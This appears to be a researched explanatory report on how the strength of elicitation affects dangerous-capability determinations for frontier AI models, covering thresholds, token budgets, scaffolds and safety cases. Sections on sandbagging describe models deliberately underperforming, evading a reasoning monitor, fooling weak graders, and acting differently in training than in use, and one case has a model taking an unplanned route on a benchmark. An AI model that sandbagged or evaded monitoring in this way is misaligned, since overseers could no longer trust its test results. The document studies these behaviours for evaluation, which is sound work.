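# How the strength of elicitation affects earlier dangerous-capability determinations

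## What is a dangerous-capability determination, and what makes its measurement strong or weak?

A dangerous-capability determination is a recorded conclusion about whether an AI model has reached a given level of harmful ability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon. The companies that develop the most capable models make most of these determinations themselves, usually before release, and government institutes and independent evaluators also run tests. Decisions about who may use a model and how closely to guard it depend on these determinations.

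In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation nonprofit METR counted twelve companies with published policies on severe risks, the earliest dating from September 2023. Nine of the policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards or other action. In seven, the company also says it intends to draw out the model's full capability when it tests. Getting a model to show what it can do is called elicitation, and it ranges from wording a prompt better to training the model further. How much elicitation testers do can determine whether a model's score crosses a threshold.

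### From a threat model to a safeguard

A developer starts from a threat model, a plausible account of how someone could use a model (or how a model could act on its own) to cause a catastrophe. From this account, the developer identifies the ability the model would need and describes it in a threshold. The developer then runs evaluations to test for that ability, makes a determination, and chooses safeguards based on it.

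Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with different safeguards, shows the steps from threat model to test results. One threat model concerns a person with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who tries to produce a known chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches the corresponding threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help such a person create or obtain the weapon and deploy it. Nobody can test this directly, so Anthropic used proxies. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks about acquiring a pathogen, and Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, against an expert average of 0.221. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. It met all five criteria for one of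 ten pathogens, and even "low concern" requires meeting them for all ten.

From this mixture of evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model may cross CB-1 and chose to treat it as if it does. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges in real time, a bounty for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

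Relating a benchmark score to a capability threshold takes a good deal of judgement. A threshold describes what people could do in the world, while a benchmark yields a percentage, so someone has to decide which percentage should cause worry. For several biology tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI used the score of an 80th-percentile expert as its indicative mark. For three newer tests, it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it acknowledged that setting the mark was difficult.

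### Reached, cannot be ruled out, not reached

OpenAI's model Astra received two different determinations within a month. The threshold was the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets given only a high-level goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The evaluations were preliminary, but strong enough that ruling it out would have been unsafe.

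By 1 September, OpenAI had run further tests and changed its wording to say, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model meets the threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known browser-engine flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a set of 20 more recent ones, and Astra again did far better than its predecessor. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

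The same Anthropic model also provides an example of a "not reached" determination, or rule-out. To cross Anthropic's second biological threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, a model would have to replace the rare specialist whose expertise is now the main barrier. Anthropic determined "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 does not cross it, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that take expertise to catch. Biologists who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its helpfulness a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4.

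The boundary between "reached" and "cannot be ruled out" is softer than the names suggest. Anthropic's executive summary states flatly that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities, whereas the detailed section describes the matter as hard to settle with full confidence. The practical difference can be small too. Already on 7 August, OpenAI was tightening security around Astra and pausing internal work that fell short of the new controls. If a company installs the safeguards either way, a weak test does limited damage. A mistaken rule-out is another matter, because the model may then go without protections that its real abilities call for. (Anthropic hedged here as well: despite the CB-2 rule-out it restricted access to the riskier kinds of biology research.)

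### What elicitation strength consists of

Elicitation strength is how extensively testers used methods, computation, expertise and access to draw out a capability. Its main components are a model variant that does not refuse, prompting, repeated attempts, inference budget, scaffold and tools, fine-tuning, expert help and restricted data.

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a test that scores a refusal as a wrong answer partly measures willingness rather than capability. One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on the tacit, hands-on knowledge involved in making biological threats, with an indicative mark of 80 percent. Astra scored 63.33 percent when refusals counted as wrong and 90.00 percent when they counted as correct. The higher figure is an upper bound, since the model would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. Testing a "helpful-only"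 variant, which lacks the training to refuse, measures capability more directly but still imperfectly. Anthropic found that its own variant still occasionally refused or underperformed, and on one protein test OpenAI's helpful-only version scored 0.35 while the ordinary model scored 0.40.

Prompting changes how the model goes about a task. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes prompts that encourage strategic thinking or break a task into parts. Sometimes a model fails only because it lacks a few facts. METR's (2024) guidelines for eliciting a model's capabilities give the example of a model that does not know how its own tools work, which a paragraph in the prompt can fix.

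When testers allow repeated attempts, they measure what the model can do at least once. ExploitBench allows five attempts and gives full credit if any one fully succeeds. If a model succeeds one time in ten and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in five attempts about 41 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). An attacker would benefit in the same way only if they could tell which attempt succeeded. That is easy with a computer exploit, which can be run to see whether it works, but much harder with a laboratory protocol.

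The inference budget is the amount of computation a model may use on a task, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). A tight budget cuts off work that was going well, but raising it helps little if the model submits its first answer unchecked. How well the model uses its budget depends partly on the scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way of working through many steps. METR's recommended minimum was step-by-step reasoning, a command line whose output the model can see, and a way to manage tasks too long for the model to process at once. A scaffold can also show the model how much budget is left.

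Fine-tuning is further training on a modest scale. METR asked for at least enough fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions and use tools reliably. Testers can also train the model on the dangerous skill itself, which matters most when an attacker might have the weights and do the same.

Users' expertise affects how much useful help they get from a model. The science graduates on Anthropic's staff who tried to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1 found that they needed their subject knowledge to ask questions that got useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. Tests with novices and tests with specialists therefore measure different things, even when the software is identical.

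Restricted data gives the model information it could not find for itself. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model received unpublished laboratory measurements for about half of a set of mutations and had to predict the rest. Because none of the results had been published, the model also could not have memorised the answers.

### Inference gain, systems gain and asset gain

*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three kinds of improvement that a model can receive without any advance in the base model. Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs, through longer reasoning or many parallel attempts. Systems gain comes from building around the model or adapting it for a purpose, including with prompts, tools, scaffolds, teams of cooperating agents and narrow fine-tuning. Asset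 gain comes from things the original developers and testers lack, such as classified data on software flaws, specialised hardware or expertise held inside governments.

Most of the components above fit this scheme. A model variant that does not refuse fits badly, because it removes an obstacle and adds no resource. The kinds also combine. For example, the skill of an agent that searches for software flaws comes partly from its tools and partly from the computation that lets it try many exploits.

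The grouping is useful because developers can anticipate some of the three kinds of gain better than others. Forecasting inference gain has some promise because regularities that relate computation to performance are emerging. Systems gain is harder to extrapolate. A good scaffold costs little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy it once its recipe is known. Even a current baseline for asset gain is hard to establish because the assets are secret or restricted, which also means that few actors can exploit them.

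Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model still sets the limit. Big Sleep, the Google DeepMind system they credit as the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw, ran on a model at or near the frontier. But they argue that cheap improvements still increase the number of people who can reach a dangerous result. That seems right, and it matters for determinations because most thresholds describe what a certain kind of person could do with the model, not the most the model could do.

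### Why success and failure weigh differently

Some notation helps from here on. Let C(M, E) be the score of model M under elicitation E, and let T be the threshold, expressed as a score on the same test. A tester who uses a particular elicitation E₀ and observes

C(M, E₀) < T

has learned something about one pair, this model under this treatment. A rule-out claims more:

C(M, E) < T for every E that matters.

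Which kinds of elicitation matter depends on the threat model. AISI notes that malicious actors differ in technical skill, knowledge of the field and access to computing power. Goemans and colleagues propose a testing standard based on what an actor with given resources could elicit in a given time. The standard should include time because a model may stay in use for years while scaffolds and prompts improve.

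The elicitation gap is the difference between the highest C(M, E) in the relevant range and the observed C(M, E₀). The rule-out is correct exactly when this gap is smaller than T − C(M, E₀), the distance from the observed score to the threshold. On a test of predicting which variants of a viral shell will package properly, Astra scored 0.528 against OpenAI's indicative mark of 0.600, so any improvement in method that raised the score by 0.072 would bring it to the mark. OpenAI's rule-out at the Critical level for biology rests on four such tests, and on others the distance was larger. To allow for capability that the test did not elicit, a tester can require the score to fall below the threshold by some margin.

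One success permanently establishes that a model can do something, because the claim requires only that some elicitation method works. The claim that a model cannot do something is harder to establish, because it covers every relevant elicitation method, including ones nobody has tried, and a failed test shows only that one attempt failed. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore concludes that a developer's evaluation is a lower bound on capability, which the developer should publish together with the elicitation conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls for academic papers to report the same conditions, because without them a claim about a model is really a claim about a testing configuration.

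A success must be genuine to count as evidence of the capability being tested. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and got in that way. This showed some ability to attack, but not quite the ability the task was meant to measure. A refusal scored as a success proves nothing about capability.

METR proposed that testers read the records of failed runs and sort the failures by type. Some are spurious, such as when a bug truncates the instructions or the model refuses. METR said testers should fix these problems and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. Others are tradeoffs, such as when a model checks each step so carefully that it exhausts its budget. Fixing a tradeoff for one task may worsen performance on another. METR calls a failure "real" when it has no obvious fix, such as when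 the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Even then, the cause may be an inadequate scaffold, so the label depends on the testers' ingenuity as well as the model's ability. METR presented the scheme as informed guesswork and had not confirmed that the categories behave as described. METR's *Resources*, an index to its testing guides, warned that misclassified failures can make the estimate too high or too low.

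All of this assumes that the model is trying. If a model sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, we can learn nothing about its limits from its failures. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the affected answers. Because Astra was following instructions, these experiments show that it can sandbag, but not that it is inclined to. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formally states the general point that behavioural tests give a lower bound on capability, but give an upper bound only if the model cooperates.

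## How much can stronger elicitation raise a measured capability?

A lower bound on capability is useful only if it is close to what the model can actually do. The best evidence of how close it is comes from experiments that compare the same model's scores under different elicitation methods. Their results vary widely. On a benchmark of medical conversations, giving models hundreds of times more tokens than usual barely changed the average score. On a set of puzzle games, a change of software raised one model's score from 17.5 to 98 percent.

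### Two early estimates

By 2023, researchers had published many techniques for improving a trained model, but each paper reported its gain on its own benchmark, so the gains were hard to compare. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

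The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is C′/C. C is the compute used to train a model that reaches performance p* when the technique is added, and C′ is the estimated compute needed to train a model that reaches p* without it.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 percent as much compute as the original training. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. A model trained with 20C but without the tools therefore still fell short of p*, so C′ is greater than 20C and the gain is greater than 20. On question answering, the largest model that Davidson and colleagues report Toolformer beating took only seven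 times its compute to train, so the gain there is greater than 7.

For most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, matching the improvement would take more than 5 times the training compute, and for many it would take more than 20 times. AISI's elicitation protocol cites a similar range of 5 to 20 times. Performance rises slowly with training compute, so a gain of 20 does not make a model 20 times more capable. The gain also depends heavily on the test. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, the estimated gain was above 3,900 on following instructions, but many other language benchmarks showed no gain. Davidson and colleagues could not run their own evaluations, so they used other people's published results and often had to compare models from different families. They put little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall pattern.

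METR (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, such as fixing a misconfigured server or answering hard science questions with a web browser. In a simple scaffold, a version of GPT-4 with only its initial training succeeded on 5 percent of tasks. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30 percent in the same scaffold. METR then worked extensively on the released version, improving the prompts and tools and training a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

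The increase from 5 to 30 percent is about as large as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. It is probably somewhat inflated, because METR spent only a day or two adapting its prompts to the raw model. The increase from 30 to 38 percent matters more for a determination made today, since testers usually start from a model that already follows instructions. METR took this smaller increase as tentative evidence that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. But METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, had left obvious techniques untried, and expected substantial room for improvement to remain. It also found that two popular scaffolds did noticeably worse than its own simplest one with the same model, so adding software can also lower a score.

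### Larger token budgets

METR's agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens on a task. Until late 2025, models usually plateaued on cyber tasks too. They lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from a mistake, and a larger token budget mostly led to more of the same failures. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, this changed with models released around November 2025.

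AISI and the security company Irregular each ran part of their private cyber tests on older and newer models, with far larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain costs about twice as much as the one before. The sums were still small for a single run, about $10 on average and under $60 at most, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several repeats of each. AISI cautioned that its samples were large enough to show the effect and too small to fix the success rates precisely. (Its example of a model that rises from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million is hypothetical.)

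The effect looks larger when expressed as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a human expert would take. AISI uses a success rate of 80 percent and normally caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) explains that AISI chose this cap to keep results comparable over the years, even though it understates what models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) compared horizons at different caps. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, the fitted trend gave roughly 2 hours at the lower budget and 14 hours at the higher one.

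The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the 4-hour one. When AISI described the test suite in May 2026, its longest task took 12 hours and only six tasks took eight hours or more, so a 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation beyond the tasks tested. In the same account, AISI reported that without the token cap the newest models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. GPT-5.5, for instance, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap.

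Longer tasks need more tokens, so evaluations with a fixed token budget miss successes on them first. AISI found that the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task grew as a power of the time a human would take, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. A one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. The estimate uses 78 of AISI's cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, which scatter widely around the trend.

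This relationship also allows a rough estimate of how much of the limit was due to the budget. If tokens were the only obstacle, a model with 20 times the budget could handle tasks 20 to about 72 times longer (20 raised to the power 1/exponent, for exponents from 1.0 down to 0.7). The measured horizons grew only six or seven times, so much of what the models failed at with 2.5 million tokens was probably beyond them at 50 million as well, at least at 80 percent reliability.

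Some individual tasks show a sharper cut-off. In AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, called *The Last Ones*, a model must complete 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model. The samples at the largest token budgets are small, though. In an earlier round of these tests, AISI ran three models about ten times each with up to 100 million tokens, and several others only five times each.

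*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) has the widest comparison across subjects. It covers six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with the same scaffold throughout and ten attempts at every task. When the text grew too long for a model to process, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. The table shows the average gain from increasing the inference budget from the top of the range common in published evaluations to the largest amount tested.

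| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Increase | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
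| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The gains in software are small partly because the usual budgets there were already large. AISI's summary of its work on these benchmarks reports that raising the budget from 1 to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. On HealthBench, by contrast, the score hardly changed even though the budget grew by a factor of 625. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam the variation is nearly as large as the average gain.

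McFadyen and colleagues also let the models submit an answer, reason further and submit another. This raised scores above those of the first submission by between 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it did not. Repeated submissions raised HealthBench scores by 14.2 points, even though a bigger budget had barely raised them.

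These gains depend on a generous scoring rule that gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. Someone who could not tell good medical advice from bad would miss part of the measured gain. The generous rule is closer to real conditions for exploits, because an attacker can test them.

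Much of the pattern seems to depend on whether an agent can check its own work. AISI concluded that extra compute helps most where an agent can run code or test an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a related difference within cybersecurity. On Cybench, a benchmark of offensive tasks, success rose with spending because the agents explored for longer, ran more commands and recovered from errors. On a benchmark of defensive investigation, extra spending and tool use brought no meaningful improvement. The paper calculated scores for smaller budgets from the same completed runs, as if each had stopped earlier. This removes random differences between runs, but an agent that knew it had a small budget might have used it more carefully, so the method may overstate what a larger budget adds.

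Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones. In the cyber data that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's shorter tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. AISI estimated that, for models released over the past year, the cyber time horizon grew about 60 percent faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An elicitation gap measured on last year's model is therefore likely to understate the gap for this year's.

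### Different software around the same model

Changing the scaffold can raise a score while using fewer tokens. The clearest example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of two-dimensional puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize. The games come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with the number people needed.

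In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol scored so poorly on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the game history once the text passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, with only a list of past moves and short notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped history with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced a sixth as many output tokens.

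OpenAI had an interest in this result, since it was defending its own model and recommending its own software service. But in September, ARC Prize itself ran a similar comparison on OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, using games that it does not publish in full. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

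| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, are the highest in their columns and come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the gain was 36 to 81 points. The real effect might be larger at some settings, because a score near 100 percent can't rise much further.

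ARC Prize published Astra's two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, together, so the difference between them does not measure progress over time. Much of the coverage missed this. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread was between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admitted that its own launch report had made the same comparison without mentioning the two harnesses. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, is large, but it excludes the further 37 points between Astra's two scores.

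The Provider Adapter scored higher and also cost less. At maximum effort, the run cost $17,332 with the Provider Adapter and $26,098 with the Standard harness. On the games that Astra solved with both, the Provider Adapter used 49 percent fewer tokens. A tester who raised the token budget but kept the Standard harness would therefore have spent more and measured a lower score.

ARC Prize now reports both results, using the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. For a dangerous-capability determination, the second result is usually more relevant, because people can use those features. OpenAI had both features switched on in ChatGPT and its coding product when it ran its July test.

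### Models built to withhold ability

An ordinary model's true capability is unknown, so an experiment can show that one elicitation method found more than another, but not how much capability remains unelicited. To measure this, researchers train a model to hide some of an ability they have already measured, then apply an elicitation method and calculate what share of the original performance it recovers.

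*The Elicitation Game* (ICML 2025) tested elicitation methods on models that showed their full ability only when given a password. Some had standard password training, and for others the researchers devised a new method of hiding the ability that made it harder to recover. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone brought out the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs) did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the models with the new method of hiding. The researchers recommend fine-tuning where testers can do it, and suggest that combining methods helps.

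Fine-tuning needs good examples to train on, and these may be scarce when a model is better at a task than the people testing it. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* describes a study of this problem by Ryd and colleagues (2026). A red team trained an open model from OpenAI to give plausible wrong answers when instructed, which it did in up to 90 percent of cases. A blue team then tried to recover the model's ability in competition mathematics, science questions and programming, with only ten examples known to be correct and weaker models to produce more examples and grade answers.

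Training on a weaker model's answers recovered between 85 and 94 percent of the original performance. With the weakest supervisor, the figure for mathematics fell to 40 percent. The ten correct examples alone recovered a surprisingly high 83 to 99 percent. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers the grader rates highly, failed almost completely when used alone. The model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the weaker grader. Training on examples before using reinforcement learning recovered 88 to 99 percent, even with the weakest supervisor.

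Those results rest on the assumption that the model could not tell training from real use. When Ryd and colleagues gave it cues that distinguished the two, it could answer correctly during training and underperform again afterwards. With the weakest supervisor, recovery then fell from 88 to 36 percent in mathematics and from 99 to 60 percent in science. In some runs, the reinforcement learning undid part of the gains from earlier training.

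In both experiments, the testers were told that there was hidden capability to recover. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team had to identify the underperforming models. It could question all five, examine their internal workings and train them further, but it still could not reliably tell which ones underperformed.

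It is hard to say how well these models represent one that learned to underperform by itself. Researchers instilled the behaviour with a short burst of narrow training, so it may be shallower and easier to remove than behaviour that developed over the whole of a model's training. The Decoder reports this limitation and also notes that the tasks were short and single-step, whereas a model doing a long piece of research would have many more chances to fail in ways that look innocent. However, Ryd and colleagues also made the test harder than it might be in practice, because the red team knew exactly how the blue team would train the model and could prepare for it. In *The Elicitation Game*, changing how the ability was hidden was enough to make prompting fail on one task, so any recovery rate partly reflects the hiding method. The rates are better evidence about which elicitation methods are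 stronger than about how much hidden ability a tester would find in a model that learned to underperform by itself.

### Combining the gains and comparing them with a threshold

Adding the separate gains from a better scaffold, a larger budget and fine-tuning to a weak test's score can greatly overestimate their combined effect. Astra scored 17.5 percent with the Standard harness at low reasoning effort. Raising the effort to maximum added 45.2 points, while switching to the Provider Adapter at low effort added 80.5. Adding both gains to the starting score gives 143.2 percent, but the measured score with both changes was 98.6 percent.

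The limit of 100 percent is one cause. Another is probably that both changes fix the same problem. A model that loses its reasoning after each move needs to think hard to reconstruct it, so extra effort helps less once the software preserves the reasoning. Similarly, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each move when it could see its earlier thoughts.

Gains can also reinforce each other. In the survey by Davidson and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text gave a compute-equivalent gain above 67 on mathematics benchmarks. When the model also produced many answers to each question and submitted the most common one, the bound rose above 2,000 on two of those benchmarks. On broader science benchmarks, the same addition raised the estimate from about 5 to above 6. These bounds are too rough for precise comparison, but they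 suggest that two techniques can combine very differently on related subjects. Davidson and colleagues left open the question of how large the total effect of many techniques would be. Eli and Joel, who extended the survey for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, judged the existing data insufficient to forecast future gains and called for experiments on how well techniques combine.

*Frontier Lag* illustrates how several weaknesses in a test, such as missing tools or a simpler scaffold, would combine if they were independent. It multiplies the share of performance that remains after each one and arrives at about 12 percent of the best available performance. Small losses add up under this assumption, since nine factors that each retain 90 percent leave only 39 percent. But the paper acknowledges that real factors interact and can compensate for one another, and that four of its comparisons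 changed the model as well as the method. The 12 percent is therefore an illustration and cannot serve as a correction factor.

Any correction would also require knowing how the model was tested, which published evaluations often don't report. *Frontier Lag* mainly audits 18,574 academic papers that evaluated language models between 2022 and early 2026. Only 18.4 percent of the full texts gave the date of the evaluation. Among those that tested reasoning models, 21.2 percent stated whether reasoning was switched on. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. That is about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The median gap was only 3.52 points among papers that stated their evaluation date and had a model on the index, so the larger figure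 may partly reflect how the audit estimated missing dates or differences between the papers. *Frontier Lag* did not rerun any of the evaluations, so it can show how old and how poorly described the tests are but not how many of their conclusions would change.

Most of the fixed-model experiments used general benchmarks. METR's 2024 task set, the puzzle games, the mathematics problems and the medical conversations were not meant to test for dangerous abilities. AISI's cyber tests come closest to what a threshold describes, although their targets are undefended or self-contained. None of these experiments measured help with a biological weapon, and the cyber gains may be a poor guide to gains there because laboratory work gives feedback much more slowly.

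Astra's score on the viral-shell test described earlier was 0.072 below OpenAI's indicative mark. A larger token budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by more than that on average, but raised HealthBench scores by far less. Neither benchmark tests the same skill as OpenAI's test, so we can't tell from these gains how much higher Astra could have scored with stronger elicitation.

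## When does a failed test show that a model lacks a capability?

A score below the threshold shows that the testers' methods did not draw out dangerous performance. To conclude that the model lacks the capability, a developer has to assume four things: the test tasks represent the real threat, the testers could get at least as much out of the model as the people they fear, the model was not withholding ability, and no much better method will arrive while anyone relies on the conclusion. If any of these assumptions is false, a dangerous model can get a low score.

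Developers can set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Engineers keep a safety case up to date until they take the system out of service. A safety case that rests on ruling out a dangerous capability is an inability argument, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries. A developer who can't support that claim has to argue instead that safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would reliably behave well.

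### Tasks that stand for the threat

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an inability argument for cyberattacks. It starts from scenarios that each specify an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone without expert skills uses a model to find and exploit software flaws in critical national infrastructure. The model counts as having the dangerous capability if it lets that person perform as well as a cybersecurity apprentice. Testers can't try this on real infrastructure, so they use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. To set the pass mark, they would ideally have non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search to help.

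This substitution works only if a model has to be good at the challenges to be good at the attack. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this requirement explicit. The inference is that a model able to carry out the attack could also solve the challenges, so a model that cannot solve them cannot carry out the attack. The first step is hard to justify. The cyber template defines a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the dangerous ability, but correlation alone doesn't support the inference, because a model might do badly on the challenges and still find another way to attack. Astra succeeded on ExploitBench by using a flaw it remembered when the task was about a different one, which shows that models do find routes the testers did not plan.

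Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may have commercial reasons to choose tasks that the model does badly on. They also note that scores on separate skills may not show what a model can do when it combines them. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) suggest that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might pick up what it lacks from material in its prompt, so these narrow failures are weak evidence of safety.

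The cyber template limits the number of scenarios by starting with the easiest attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This makes sense for familiar kinds of attack, but nobody can list new kinds in advance. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release and a written procedure for revising the safety case. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could spread faster than monitoring detects it.

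### Testers who can outdo the attackers

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a human adversary could get out of a model by prompting, scaffolding or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model might do if inputs in deployment trigger behaviour that did not appear in testing. Testers use much the same techniques for both, but the conclusions need different support.

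The human-bounding kind depends on whether the red team standing in for the attackers has more labour and skill than they do. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, and each is probably more skilled. They can't outdo everyone who works on open models, but they can read the same published research as the terrorists. This advantage lasts only if the red team keeps testing, because last year's result doesn't cover methods published this year.

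Testers can also have better access than attackers. A developer's staff can use a model that does not refuse and can fine-tune it, while the public may have only a monitored online service. Barnett and Thiergart think this difference could justify a claim that elicitation was adequate for misuse risks. But ruling out the capability then depends on security, because if someone steals or publishes the weights, attackers can do nearly everything the testers could. A developer who relies on better access therefore also has to show that the weights are safe from the attackers in question.

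The comparison is hardest to make for states, because outsiders can't estimate their asset gain. Barnett and Thiergart note that a sophisticated attacker may find it easier to do the work directly than to elicit it from a mediocre model. But this is less reassuring if the model saves enough labour, even if its work is below human standard, because automation can make attacks possible on a new scale.

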